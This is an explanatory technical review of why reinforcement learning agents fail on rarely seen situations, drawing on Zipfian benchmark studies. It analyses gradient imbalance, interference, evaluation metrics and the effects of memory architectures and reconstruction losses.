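# Memory architectures and self-supervised auxiliary losses as remedies for poor rare-case performance in reinforcement learning agents

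## Why do reinforcement learning agents fail in situations they rarely meet?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as a camera image or a line of text, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends, for example, when the agent picks up the object it was meant to find, picks up the wrong one, or runs out of time. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones, so the goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

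Reinforcement learning agents learn to maximize expected return, which is an average over the situations they meet in training. If some situations occur in almost every episode and others in one out of ten thousand, an agent can come close to the maximum while handling the infrequent ones badly. A rare case is one of these infrequent situations, and it may be an object, a task, a map or a goal.

Rare cases are often the ones that matter most. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, which sees lane markers far more often than it sees a person in the road, though the right action matters much more around the person. Driving data contain very few of these critical events. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, cite an estimate that cars as safe as human drivers would cover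 about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. Animals face a similar problem. Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, point out that a deer that has just escaped a predator at a watering place needs to learn from that escape, rather than gradually over many.

### The parts of an agent

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The agents of Chan and colleagues use a network made up of an encoder, a memory core and output heads. The encoder turns each raw observation into a vector of numbers, using a small convolutional network for images and a separate network for words. The memory core combines these vectors across steps, so that the agent can act on something it saw earlier. By default, the memory core is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates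 an internal state at each step and carries it forward to the next. The heads are layers that turn the memory core's output into action probabilities (a policy head), an estimate of the reward still to come (a value head), or an estimate of the reward to come after each possible action (a Q-value head). The network uses the same weights in every situation, common or rare.

Three training algorithms recur in this literature. IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) runs many actors in parallel and sends their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the actors' policies lagging slightly behind its own. V-MPO (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) improves the policy using its own recent experience and a learned estimate of each state's value. R2D2 (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*) is a recurrent form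 of Q-learning that trains on stored past experience and draws the surprising parts more often.

### Skewed experience, and the average that hides it

Word frequencies in natural language follow a pattern known as Zipf's law: a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Chan and colleagues use the general form of this pattern to decide how often an agent meets each situation. If x is a situation's rank, with 1 the most common, then

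p(x) = (1/Z) · (1/x^α)

where Z is the sum of 1/x^α over all the ranks, so that the probabilities add up to one. The exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 every situation is equally likely. With fifty objects and α = 1, the commonest is fifty times as frequent as the rarest. At α = 3 it is 125,000 times as frequent: a single draw produces the commonest object 83 percent of the time and one of the top three 97 percent of the time, while the ten rarest objects together come up less than once in ten thousand draws.

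When some situations are much more common than others, an average score can hide failures on the rare ones. Suppose a robot sorts ten kinds of parcel. One kind makes up 91 percent of the traffic, and the other nine make up 1 percent each. The robot always sorts the common kind correctly but gets each of the others right only one time in three. It therefore sorts 94 percent of the day's parcels correctly. If every kind counts equally, however, its average accuracy is 40 percent, and on the rare kinds alone it is 33 percent.

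Chan and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated room with three objects and instructed it to lift one of them. The objects came from a set of fifty, with α = 3. After training with IMPALA, the agent succeeded in 99.9 percent of episodes drawn from its training distribution, but in only 59 percent when the room held only objects from the rarest ten. Lifting one of the three at random would succeed about a third of the time, so the agent had learned a little about these objects. When all fifty objects were equally likely, it succeeded in only 65 percent of episodes, probably because at this exponent nearly every object outside the top few is rare. Rare objects appear more often than they would in single draws, because each room must hold three different objects, but by a rough calculation the instruction still names one of the rarest ten in fewer than one training episode in a thousand.

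### What frequency does to the gradient

Why does a network with ample capacity for fifty objects learn so few of them well? Suppose that situation k makes up a share pₖ of training, and write Jₖ(θ) for the expected reward in that situation when the network has weights θ. Then the quantity that training maximises is

J(θ) = Σ pₖ Jₖ(θ)

and its gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

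∇J(θ) = Σ pₖ ∇Jₖ(θ).

A situation that fills one ten-thousandth of training adds one ten-thousandth of its own gradient to the expected update. Gradients also differ in size, so a rare situation with small gradients has even less influence. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some language-model tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the updates, even though the model does not learn correspondingly more from them.

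Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work out the consequence in a deliberately simple model. Each class of data has its own weight w, whose ideal value is zero, and gradient descent with step size η acts on the frequency-weighted sum of the losses. After t steps the remaining error is

wₖ(t) = (1 − ηpₖ)ᵗ · wₖ(0).

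With a step size of η = 1, ten steps reduce the error on a class that makes up half the data to less than a thousandth of its initial value. When a class makes up only a thousandth of the data, 99 percent of the error remains after ten steps, and halving it takes about 700 steps. A larger step size does not solve this, because it destabilises learning on the most common class first.

It is tempting to stop there, but the formula cannot be the whole explanation. Kunstner and colleagues' main point is that Adam, a popular optimiser, suffers much less from this problem than plain gradient descent does. Adam rescales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, and in the simple model this makes pₖ cancel out. When they trained a small GPT-2 language model, gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.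 Chan and colleagues trained their IMPALA agents with Adam, and the agents failed on rare objects all the same. Kunstner and colleagues also show that imbalance alone need not slow learning down: if the examples are nearly orthogonal, so that learning one leaves the others untouched, gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast. (Their experiments are in supervised learning, where the correct answer accompanies every example.)

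Gradient estimates are also noisy, because the learner computes them from batches of samples, most of which contain few rare cases or none. Liu and Feng treat the extreme case, in which ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average and only a fraction ρ of events is informative. They compare an estimate from all the data with one that counts only the rare events. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second, provided that the squared size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the event is rare. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, a value they consider realistic for driving, the variance is at least a million times larger. Training on the rare events alone would avoid this, but Liu and Feng regard identifying those events as the hard part, since near misses are informative as well as crashes, and much of the run-up to a crash is not.

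### How common cases overwrite rare ones

Slow learning and noisy learning would still be learning. Because all situations share one network, an update that helps a common case can also undo what the agent knew about a rare one. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analyse this exactly in a tiny problem with two contexts and two actions, where each context rewards a different action. The policy has some weights specific to each context and one that both share, a general preference for the first action over the second. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two contexts, and abbreviate gₖ = Jₖ(1 − Jₖ). If training follows the sum of the two gradients, J₁ changes at the rate

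2g₁² − g₁g₂.

The second term is the interference from the shared weight. Suppose the agent acts correctly a tenth of the time in the first context and half the time in the second. Then J₁ changes at a rate of 2(0.09)² − (0.09)(0.25), or about −0.006. Performance in the first context gets worse, even though the update includes its gradient, while performance in the second improves. Schaul and colleagues describe such regions as winner-take-all.

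Their two contexts are equally frequent. Including the frequencies p₁ and p₂ (a small extension of their algebra, not a result they report) changes the rate to 2p₁g₁² − p₂g₁g₂. If the agent handles both contexts equally well, its performance in the first then deteriorates whenever that context is less than half as frequent as the second. The interference fades once the agent has mastered the common context, because g₂ then approaches zero, and performance in the rare context can begin to recover. Recovery is slow, however, because g₁ is also small when J₁ is close to zero. If this account is right, an agent that fails on rare cases has not necessarily reached its limit, and Chan and colleagues say that their agents' scores might have kept rising slowly with longer training. It is uncertain how much of this analysis, which uses only a handful of weights, applies to a full agent, though Schaul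 and colleagues believe that such interference is common in neural networks.

### Skew from the environment and skew from the agent

The skew described so far is environment-driven, meaning that the environment presents few cases of some kind and the agent can do nothing about it. Reinforcement learning can also produce agent-driven skew, because the agent learns only from what happens after the actions it takes, and it comes to prefer actions that have already been rewarded. Chan and colleagues suggest that environment-driven skew may aggravate agent-driven skew. If one goal is rewarding more often than the rest, the agent may pursue it wherever it can and never find out when the other goals would have been rewarding.

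In the small problem above, the strength of learning in context k is proportional to Jₖ(1 − Jₖ) for an agent that learns from its own attempts, where Jₖ is its chance of acting correctly. For a supervised learner, which sees the right answer every time, it is proportional to 1 − Jₖ. When Jₖ is one in a hundred, the agent's learning signal is a hundred times weaker than the supervised learner's, because the agent must first choose the right action by chance before any reward can reinforce it. The agent stays bad at rare situations because it seldom meets them, and because it is bad at them, it learns little when it does meet them.

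Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a similar spiral in small language models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but after two failures, switching to another tool is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often that switch appeared in the games the models first learned from. When it appeared in one of 23 such decisions, nine out of ten runs of reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts learned to make it. When it appeared in one of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the models had given it at the start. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 level. The parallel with the fifty-object experiment is loose, because that experiment had rare situations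 rather than a rare correct action. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same loop in generative models more broadly, where standard training can make rare, high-reward attempts so unlikely that the model hardly ever samples them again.

A direct test by Chan and colleagues is evidence against blaming agent-driven skew too heavily. They expected a supervised classifier, which faces only the environment's skew, to do better on rare objects than an agent, which faces both kinds. Their task showed two objects, one on the left and one on the right. They trained the agent to walk to the named object and the classifier to answer "left" or "right". On rare objects the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64; with all objects equally likely, the scores were 0.78 and 0.79. The researchers tentatively suggest that the agent makes up for its disadvantage by seeing each object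 from many distances and angles. The task also leaves little room for agent-driven skew, because the instruction determines which object to approach and the agent cannot keep choosing a favourite. The result might differ in an environment where the agent could choose its own goals. Still, the environment's skew seems to be enough to cause the kind of failure that the fifty-object experiment measures. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) finds a related weakness in robot policies trained by supervision, which tend to fall back on the actions of common tasks when given rare ones.

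### Two families of remedy

If slow, shared weights are the problem, one remedy is to rely on them less. An agent with a memory might store its few rare experiences and retrieve one when a similar situation arises, without waiting for thousands of small updates to accumulate. Chan and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues both take encouragement from an influential theory of the brain, in which the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly while the cortex learns general structure slowly. The other remedy is to give the weights more to learn from by adding a self-supervised loss, a training objective whose targets come from the observations themselves. For instance, the network might have to reconstruct the image it has just seen. Such a loss produces a gradient whether or not the agent earned any reward, so even a failed encounter with a rare object can help build features that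 distinguish it from other objects. The skew towards common situations still affects both remedies. A memory can return only what the agent has met and stored, and a self-supervised loss averaged over ordinary training data also gives more weight to common observations.

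## How is performance on rare cases measured, and how badly do standard agents do?

To tell whether memory or an auxiliary loss helps with rare cases, researchers need a score in which rare cases count. Chan and colleagues built three simulated environments for this purpose. In each, they set how often every situation comes up during training, then test the trained agent under two other distributions. Uniform evaluation makes all the training situations equally likely, while rare evaluation samples equally from only the rarest 20 percent. An agent could in principle raise its score on rare situations by doing worse on common ones, so they use uniform evaluation to detect this.

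### The three environments

The fifty-object experiment takes place in Zipf's Playroom, a 3D room that the agent sees in the first person as a small colour image. The agent also reads a written instruction. Everything in the room starts in a random position, so the agent cannot memorise a route. In the lifting task, where α = 3, lifting the named object earns a reward of 1, lifting any other object earns nothing, and the episode ends either way.

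The putting task adds a test of composition, the ability to combine skills learned separately. The agent must pick up the named object and put it in the correct one of two places. Chan and colleagues train the agent on three tasks at once: lifting an object, putting it near the correct place, and putting it exactly there. The lifting task covers all fifty objects, with α = 2, but both putting tasks use only the ten most frequent ones. In rare evaluation, the agent must put away the ten rarest objects, which it has never been rewarded for putting anywhere. To succeed, it must combine what it learned about these objects from lifting with what it learned about putting from other objects.

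Zipf's Labyrinth makes some tasks rarer than others. It uses the 30 first-person tasks of DM-Lab, which is built on the engine of the video game Quake III Arena. The tasks range from maze exploration and laser tag to following instructions and psychology-style memory tests. Chan and colleagues change only how often each task appears, with α = 1. They rank the tasks in DM-Lab's original order, which groups similar tasks together, so whole families of tasks become rare. To check that the results do not depend on this order, they also train agents with the ranks reversed.

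Zipf's Gridworld is a simpler and faster 2D environment seen from above. It has twenty fixed maps, each with nine rooms and twenty objects. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it, with a picture of the target object in the corner of its view. Touching the target earns the reward, and touching anything else ends the episode without one. The frequencies of maps, and of goals within each map, follow Zipfian distributions with α = 2. Because the starting point and objects never move within a map, the agent can succeed by memorising a route to each goal. It does not have to learn a general search strategy, such as walking through the rooms and avoiding whatever does not match the picture, which should also work on rare maps.

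### How rare is rare?

The rarest 20 percent means something quite different in each environment. In the Gridworld, the four rarest of the twenty maps have a combined probability of

(1/17² + 1/18² + 1/19² + 1/20²) / (1/1² + 1/2² + … + 1/20²) = 0.0118 / 1.596 ≈ 0.0074.

Goals follow the same distribution as maps, so the four rarest goals on a map also have a combined probability of 0.0074. Rare evaluation requires a rare goal on a rare map, which has a probability of 0.0074² in training, or about 0.000055. That is about 1 episode in 18,000. These cases are the rarest 4 percent of situations, not the rarest 20 percent, because they cover 16 of the 400 pairs of map and goal. The most common pair makes up 39 percent of training episodes, while the rarest comes up about once in 400,000.

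In the Labyrinth, the six rarest of the thirty tasks have a combined probability of

(1/25 + 1/26 + … + 1/30) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30) = 0.219 / 3.995 ≈ 0.055.

These six tasks make up 5.5 percent of training episodes, a thousand times the share of the Gridworld's rare cases. Even the rarest task comes up once in 120 episodes. With uniform training the six would make up 20 percent, so the skew cuts their share by less than a factor of four.

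The Playroom lies between the two. In the lifting practice for the putting task, where α = 2, the ten rarest objects together come up about once in 330 draws, roughly thirty times as often as in the lifting task.

### What the standard agents score

The table shows Chan and colleagues' results for their three standard algorithms, each with an LSTM as its memory core. The figures are success rates, except in the Labyrinth, where a score of 1 is human level. For the putting task, the training score is for the ten frequent objects.

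| Environment | Algorithm | Training distribution | Uniform evaluation | Rare evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | IMPALA | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| | V-MPO | 0.970 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | R2D2 | 1.000 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Playroom, putting | IMPALA | 0.987 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| | V-MPO | 0.091 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | R2D2 | 0.977 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Labyrinth, forward | IMPALA | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
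| | R2D2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Labyrinth, reversed | IMPALA | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| | R2D2 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Gridworld | IMPALA | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| | R2D2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would succeed, which in lifting is about a third of the time. (Chan and colleagues describe the objects as drawn both independently and without replacement, which cannot both be true. If a room can contain two copies of the same object, guessing does slightly better, reaching 0.40 when only the ten rarest objects are used.) In putting, placing a random object in a random place succeeds one time in six. In the Gridworld, an agent that ignores the picture and always walks into some object succeeds exactly one time in twenty under uniform evaluation, whichever objects it prefers.

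V-MPO succeeded in 97 percent of its lifting episodes in training but did barely better than guessing under uniform evaluation. An agent can score very well in training by learning the names of only the few dominant objects. Chan and colleagues warn against judging V-MPO by this result, since they could not find good settings for it, and in the putting task it hardly learned to handle even the frequent objects.

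For IMPALA and R2D2, lifting scores fall only a little from uniform to rare evaluation, partly because uniform evaluation already mostly tests infrequent objects. In uniform evaluation, a room may contain one unfamiliar object and two familiar ones, so an agent can find the unfamiliar one by elimination. In rare evaluation, all three objects come from the rarest ten, so the agent has no familiar objects to rule out. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the loss of this shortcut rather than worse knowledge of the rarest objects.

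The drop is steepest in the Gridworld, where IMPALA scores 0.69 under uniform evaluation but 0.24 on the 16 rare pairs of map and goal. If the agent always solves a given pair or never does, 0.24 means it solves about four of the 16. Rare failures alone can't explain its training score of 0.85. The rarest 31 percent of the 400 pairs make up less than 0.3 percent of training episodes, so an agent that failed only on those would still succeed more than 99 percent of the time in training. IMPALA must also have been failing in some fairly common situations, so the Gridworld results reflect both poor rare-case performance and incomplete learning of the training task.

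### Why the Labyrinth shows no drop

In the Labyrinth, IMPALA scores 0.31 on all tasks and 0.32 on the rare ones, and the rare tasks also score slightly higher when the task order is reversed. If the comparison is between uniform and rare evaluation, these numbers do not support Chan and colleagues' claim that performance is consistently lower on rare scenarios than in more frequent situations. The most likely reason is that the thirty tasks differ in difficulty, so a score on six of them depends on which six they are.

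Espeholt and colleagues trained a single IMPALA agent on all thirty tasks and published its score on each, along with the human and random-policy scores behind the human-level scale. With the random policy set at 0, humans at 1, and anything above human level counted as 1, their agent averages 0.49 over the thirty tasks. It averages 0.70 on the six tasks that are rare in the forward order, all of them exploration tasks. These tasks are easier than average for an IMPALA agent, so a rare score of 0.32 is poor and reflects a real loss, even though it equals the uniform score.

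This works less well for the reversed order. The six tasks that are rare there average 0.49 in the reference scores, the same as the whole collection, so if rarity hurt an agent's performance, it should score lower on them than on the rest. But IMPALA scored 0.35 on them and 0.31 overall. Perhaps a task that still fills about 1 percent of a long training run is not rare enough to hurt performance, or perhaps the differences are noise, since the standard errors across tasks are about 0.05.

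Comparing the training distribution with uniform evaluation gives a clearer result. In the forward order, IMPALA scores 0.55 when tasks are weighted by training frequency and 0.31 when they are weighted equally. Task difficulty probably doesn't explain this gap, because the reference scores average 0.47 when weighted by the forward frequencies, slightly below their unweighted average of 0.49. In the reversed order, weighting the reference scores by training frequency gives 0.56, so the common tasks are easier, and difficulty could account for perhaps half of IMPALA's fall from 0.45 to 0.31. These comparisons are approximate because the reference agent comes from a different training run with different settings. Still, the Labyrinth agents seem to have learned common tasks at the expense of the others, even though the six rarest tasks do not stand out.

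### How far to trust the numbers

Chan and colleagues estimate each score from 1,000 evaluation episodes, which gives a sampling error of about 0.015 for a success rate near 0.6. They train three copies of each agent from different random starting weights and report the median run. For that run, they take the median score over a late stretch of training. In the Playroom, for example, they use the stretch between 300,000 and 400,000 network updates. They say the agents would mostly have ranked the same over other stretches.

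Three runs is a small sample, and the error margins may make the runs look more consistent than they are. For the Playroom and the Gridworld, the margin is the median absolute deviation across runs, which with three runs is the distance from the middle score to the nearer of the other two. A score of 0.65 ± 0.02 therefore means that one other run came within 0.02 of it, but the third could be much further away. In the Labyrinth, the margin measures how much scores vary between tasks, not between runs.

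Chan and colleagues write that their experiments lack the statistical power to support much interpretation of differences between the baseline agents, and that they did not aim to measure each baseline precisely. They conclude only that existing methods do not consistently handle skewed experience, not that these methods never can. Even with only three runs, the fall from 0.999 in training to 0.59 on rare objects is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of 0.03 between two agents could easily be. Many of the reported effects of changing the memory core or adding a self-supervised loss are not much larger than that.

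For all of these results, Chan and colleagues chose the agents' settings, such as the learning rate, by an informal manual search guided only by scores on the skewed training distribution. This makes the test fair, since no agent was tuned to do well on the rare cases. It also resembles practice, where developers may not know which situations will turn out to be rare. But in lifting, almost every version of the agent scores 0.999 in training, so training scores barely distinguish settings that help with rare objects from settings that don't. The baselines may have had better settings for rare cases that this search could not identify.

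### Is the problem peculiar to reinforcement learning?

On the left-or-right "finding" task, Chan and colleagues' supervised classifier did no better on rare objects than their agent (0.64 against 0.66), and both scored 1.00 on the training distribution. The two had the same encoders, but the classifier saw only the first image of each episode. Their learning curves are also very similar when plotted against the number of updates, though each update uses different amounts of data for the two, because the agent learns from long sequences of images and the classifier from single images.

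Both scores are closer to chance than they look, because the same object sometimes appears on both sides, and then either answer counts as correct. If the two objects are drawn independently, this happens in one in ten rare test rooms, and guessing succeeds 55 percent of the time. The agent and the classifier therefore each beat guessing by only about ten points on rare objects. Duplicates would be far more common in training, appearing in about 70 percent of rooms when α = 3, as in lifting.

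Robots trained by imitation, which also learn from correct examples, are further evidence that the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each task has 38 to 47 human demonstrations in the balanced version, while the skewed version ranges from 46 for the most common task to 5 for the rarest. With skewed data, average success fell from 74 to 54 percent on the three most common tasks and from 43 to 15 percent on the other seven. The robot also tended to fail earlier in the task. On the seven less common tasks, the risk of failing to reach the object rose fourfold, while the risk of failing after reaching it rose by about 64 percent.

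Skew accounts for only part of this effect, because the skewed version also has fewer demonstrations in total, 154 against 435 in the balanced one. The results also vary between research groups. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* repeats the comparison with the same small model, MiniVLA. On the most common task, success rose from 57 percent with balanced data to 68 percent with skewed data, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it fell from 79 to 57 percent. On the rarest task, the robot never succeeded in either study after five demonstrations, though with balanced data it had succeeded 11 percent of the time in one study and 26 percent in the other.

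The same paper includes a small experiment that resembles the finding task. A robot must fetch one of two objects, on the left or the right of a container, and one object has up to twenty times as many demonstrations as the other. The greater the imbalance, the more often the robot set off towards the common object when the instruction named the rare one. Swapping which object was common reversed the preference, so it was not a bias towards one side. (Because the number of demonstrations of the common object stayed fixed, greater imbalance also meant fewer demonstrations of the rare one.)

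### Later benchmarks

Few later studies score reinforcement learning agents by how often each situation occurred in training. The main exception is Fernandes and colleagues, who tested their own method on smaller versions of the Gridworld (10 maps and 10 objects) and the Labyrinth (6 tasks), and on a new environment, Zipf's 3DWorld. The new environment is a first-person counterpart of the Gridworld, with 7 maps and 5 objects in each. The agent sees the colour of its target and the number of the current map in a corner of the image, and has 200 steps to reach the target. Their plain IMPALA agent, without the additions they propose, had these success rates, in percent:

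| Environment | Training distribution | Uniform evaluation | Rare evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 10 × 10 | 88.3 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| 3DWorld | 95.9 | 65.6 | 33.3 |
| Labyrinth, 6 tasks, forward | 63.3 | 27.9 | 5.0 |
| Labyrinth, 6 tasks, reversed | 53.8 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Here the Labyrinth does show a clear drop on rare tasks in both orders, and this time difficulty is unlikely to explain it. If the rarest fifth of the six tasks means only the single rarest one, Espeholt and colleagues' agent reached 0.54 of human level on the rare task in the forward order and 0.58 on the rare task in the reverse order, close to its average of 0.55 across all six.

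Fernandes and colleagues report worse Gridworld figures than Chan and colleagues, although their world is smaller. They say that they could not reproduce the original results on 20 maps and 20 objects with their own version of IMPALA, and that they did not have access to DeepMind's training code. Limited computing power restricted them to 40 million training steps. Chan and colleagues trained their Gridworld agents for up to 3 million updates, each on at least one sequence of 128 steps, which is nearly ten times as much experience or more. Shorter training might by itself explain a score of zero on rare cases, since agents learn those last.

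Shrinking the Gridworld also makes the rare score coarse. The two rarest goals on the two rarest maps give only four pairs, and because nothing in a map moves, an agent tends to master a pair completely or not at all. A rise from 0 to 25 percent therefore means that the agent learned one more route. All five agents in Fernandes and colleagues' main Gridworld comparison have rare scores within half a point of 0 or 25 percent.

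Other papers use similar language but measure different things. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) borrows the Gridworld but does not compare trained agents. It derives lower bounds on a learner's error when the skew of the environments differs from what the learner assumed beforehand. *CoIRL-AD* (2025), on a driving system that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, reports results on two "long-tail" sets of scenes. One contains 2,247 scenes in which the new system or an older one planned a path too far from the recorded one, and the other contains 124 scenes in which either system's plan led to a collision. These criteria select hard scenes, which may or may not be rare. For example, a busy junction can be hard for a driving system even if it turns up on every trip.

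## Does a better memory within the episode help?

The standard agents all used an LSTM to carry information from one step to the next. If they fail on rare cases partly because they lose track of what they have seen during an episode, a better memory should raise their scores on those cases. Chan and colleagues replaced the LSTM in their IMPALA agent with a transformer and, separately, with a network that has no memory. On rare cases the transformer did no better than the LSTM, and in some environments it did much worse.

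### How the three cores work

The memoryless core is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary network layers. If xₜ is the encoder's output at step t, the core's output is

hₜ = F(xₜ).

An agent with this core acts only on its current observation. Once it turns away from an object, that object no longer affects its choices.

An LSTM adds a cell state c, a vector that passes from each step to the next:

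cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector gₜ holds possible new content, which the network computes from xₜ and the previous output hₜ₋₁. The network also computes three gates from the same inputs, with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old state stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the state reaches the rest of the network. Suppose one entry of the state registers a cup on the agent's left. If the forget gate for that entry stays at 0.99, 37 percent of the signal remains after 100 steps, compared with less than 0.01 percent if the gate stays at 0.9. Everything the agent remembers about the episode has to fit into the state vector, which has 512 entries in Chan and colleagues' agents.

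A transformer keeps a separate record of each past step. From the vector for each step s, a layer computes a key kₛ and a value vₛ, and from the current step it computes a query qₜ. It then compares the query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

wₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ)

yₜ = Σₛ wₛ vₛ

The sums run over the current step and the earlier steps in memory. If the query closely matches the key from the step when the cup was in view, that step gets most of the weight, and the layer returns that step's value almost unchanged. It makes little difference whether that was five steps ago or three hundred.

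Transformers are hard to train by reinforcement learning. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, trained several versions on DM-Lab's thirty tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and a human 100. A conventional TransformerXL, a variant that can attend to a long stretch of earlier steps, scored 5. Their Gated TransformerXL, the version that Chan and colleagues adopted, scored 117.6, against 99.3 for an LSTM. It normalises the input to each part of a layer instead of the output, and it combines the old vector e with the new material y through a gate:

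e′ = (1 − z) ⊙ e + z ⊙ ẽ

Here ẽ is a mixture of e and y, and the entries of z lie between 0 and 1. Parisotto and colleagues set the gate's starting bias so that z begins at about 0.12, so each layer initially passes on almost nine-tenths of its input unchanged. The agent therefore starts out nearly memoryless and can learn to react to what is in front of it before it learns to use the past. The gated transformer also had about seven times as many weights as the LSTM, but size does not explain the whole difference, since a version with a third of those weights still scored 111.5.

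### What happened when the core changed

The table gives Chan and colleagues' scores on rare evaluation, with scores on uniform evaluation in brackets. The last column shows the transformer agent when it is also trained to reconstruct its current observation (the image and any instruction).

| Environment | MLP | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.45 (0.47) | 0.59 (0.65) | 0.46 (0.46) | 0.52 (0.57) |
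| Playroom, putting | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.49 (0.62) | 0.43 (0.59) | 0.36 (0.50) |
| Gridworld | 0.13 (0.77) | 0.24 (0.69) | 0.22 (0.82) | 0.23 (0.70) |
| Labyrinth, forward | 0.14 (0.17) | 0.32 (0.31) | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.29 (0.31) |
| Labyrinth, reversed | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.35 (0.31) | 0.22 (0.22) | 0.36 (0.28) |

Some memory is clearly better than none. The LSTM beats the MLP on rare cases in every row, but in most rows its lead is similar under uniform evaluation. In lifting, for example, the LSTM leads by 0.14 on rare objects and 0.18 on all objects. Memory seems to help generally in tasks where the agent has to look around, with no special benefit for rare cases. The Gridworld is the only task where the LSTM leads on rare cases and trails on the rest. Rare evaluation there covers just 16 pairs of map and goal, so the difference between 0.13 and 0.24 is about two more pairs solved.

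The transformer's Gridworld result is more informative. Its uniform score of 0.82 is the best of any agent in the study. If an agent either solves a pair every time or never does, the transformer solves about 328 of the 400 pairs and the LSTM about 276. The transformer gets further down the frequency ranking, but its roughly fifty extra pairs don't seem to include any of the rarest 16, where the two agents score 0.22 and 0.24.

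In lifting, the transformer trails the LSTM by 0.13 on rare objects, although the two have the same training score.

The putting scores are 0.43 for the transformer and 0.49 for the LSTM, but the transformer's score has a deviation of 0.24 across its three runs. If 0.43 is the middle score, the other two runs were each at least 0.24 away from it, so one scored 0.19 or less, hardly better than guessing, and the other scored at least 0.67. The best transformer run may well have handled rare objects better than a typical LSTM run. It is hard to conclude anything about the architecture from these runs, except that its training was unreliable.

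The Labyrinth result is the most surprising. Parisotto and colleagues divide the 30 tasks into eight that depend on memory and 22 that mostly require quick reactions, and the gated transformer's advantage over the LSTM was largest on the memory tasks. The six rarest tasks in Chan and colleagues' forward order are all memory tasks, so they should suit the transformer, but it scored 0.05, below even the memoryless agent's 0.14.

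Rarity might explain the transformer's weaker result, if a transformer needs more experience than an LSTM before its memory becomes useful. But in the reversed order, where the same six tasks make up 61 percent of training, the transformer still scores only 0.35 on its training distribution, against 0.45 for the LSTM. This is evidence that rarity is not the full explanation. The transformer also trailed the LSTM on common tasks. Other differences between the two studies could also matter. Parisotto and colleagues used V-MPO, 12 layers instead of four, and 10 billion steps of experience. Their settings for these tasks also include pixel control, an auxiliary loss that trains the network to find actions that change the image.

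That last difference may be important, because adding reconstruction losses to Chan and colleagues' transformer raised its rare score in the forward Labyrinth from 0.05 to 0.29. The losses also helped in lifting and the reversed Labyrinth, but they made almost no difference to rare cases in the Gridworld and lowered the rare score in putting. They also cut the training score on frequent objects in putting from 0.96 to 0.80, so the agent had not mastered even those objects. With these losses, the transformer never beat the plain LSTM on rare cases by more than 0.01.

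### What an episode can and cannot teach

A better record of the episode does little because the agent needs to know what the instruction means before the episode starts. Suppose the instruction is to lift a whisk, which the agent has rarely met, in a room with two other unfamiliar objects. The agent can see all three objects and read the word "whisk", but nothing connects the word to one of them. Even a perfect memory would only help it recall where each object stood, without identifying the whisk. The only feedback comes when it lifts something, and then the episode is over. Because the agent starts every episode with an empty memory core, it can know the word only if earlier episodes have changed its weights.

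The left-or-right finding task fits this account. Both objects were in view from the start, so the task required no memory, and a classifier that saw a single image did about as well on rare objects as an LSTM agent. The two learned in different ways, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. The forward Labyrinth also fits, because in some of its rare tasks the agent must find a goal in a maze and then return to it from a new starting point. The agent can learn the goal's location during the episode, and the LSTM agent scores more than twice as high as the memoryless agent.

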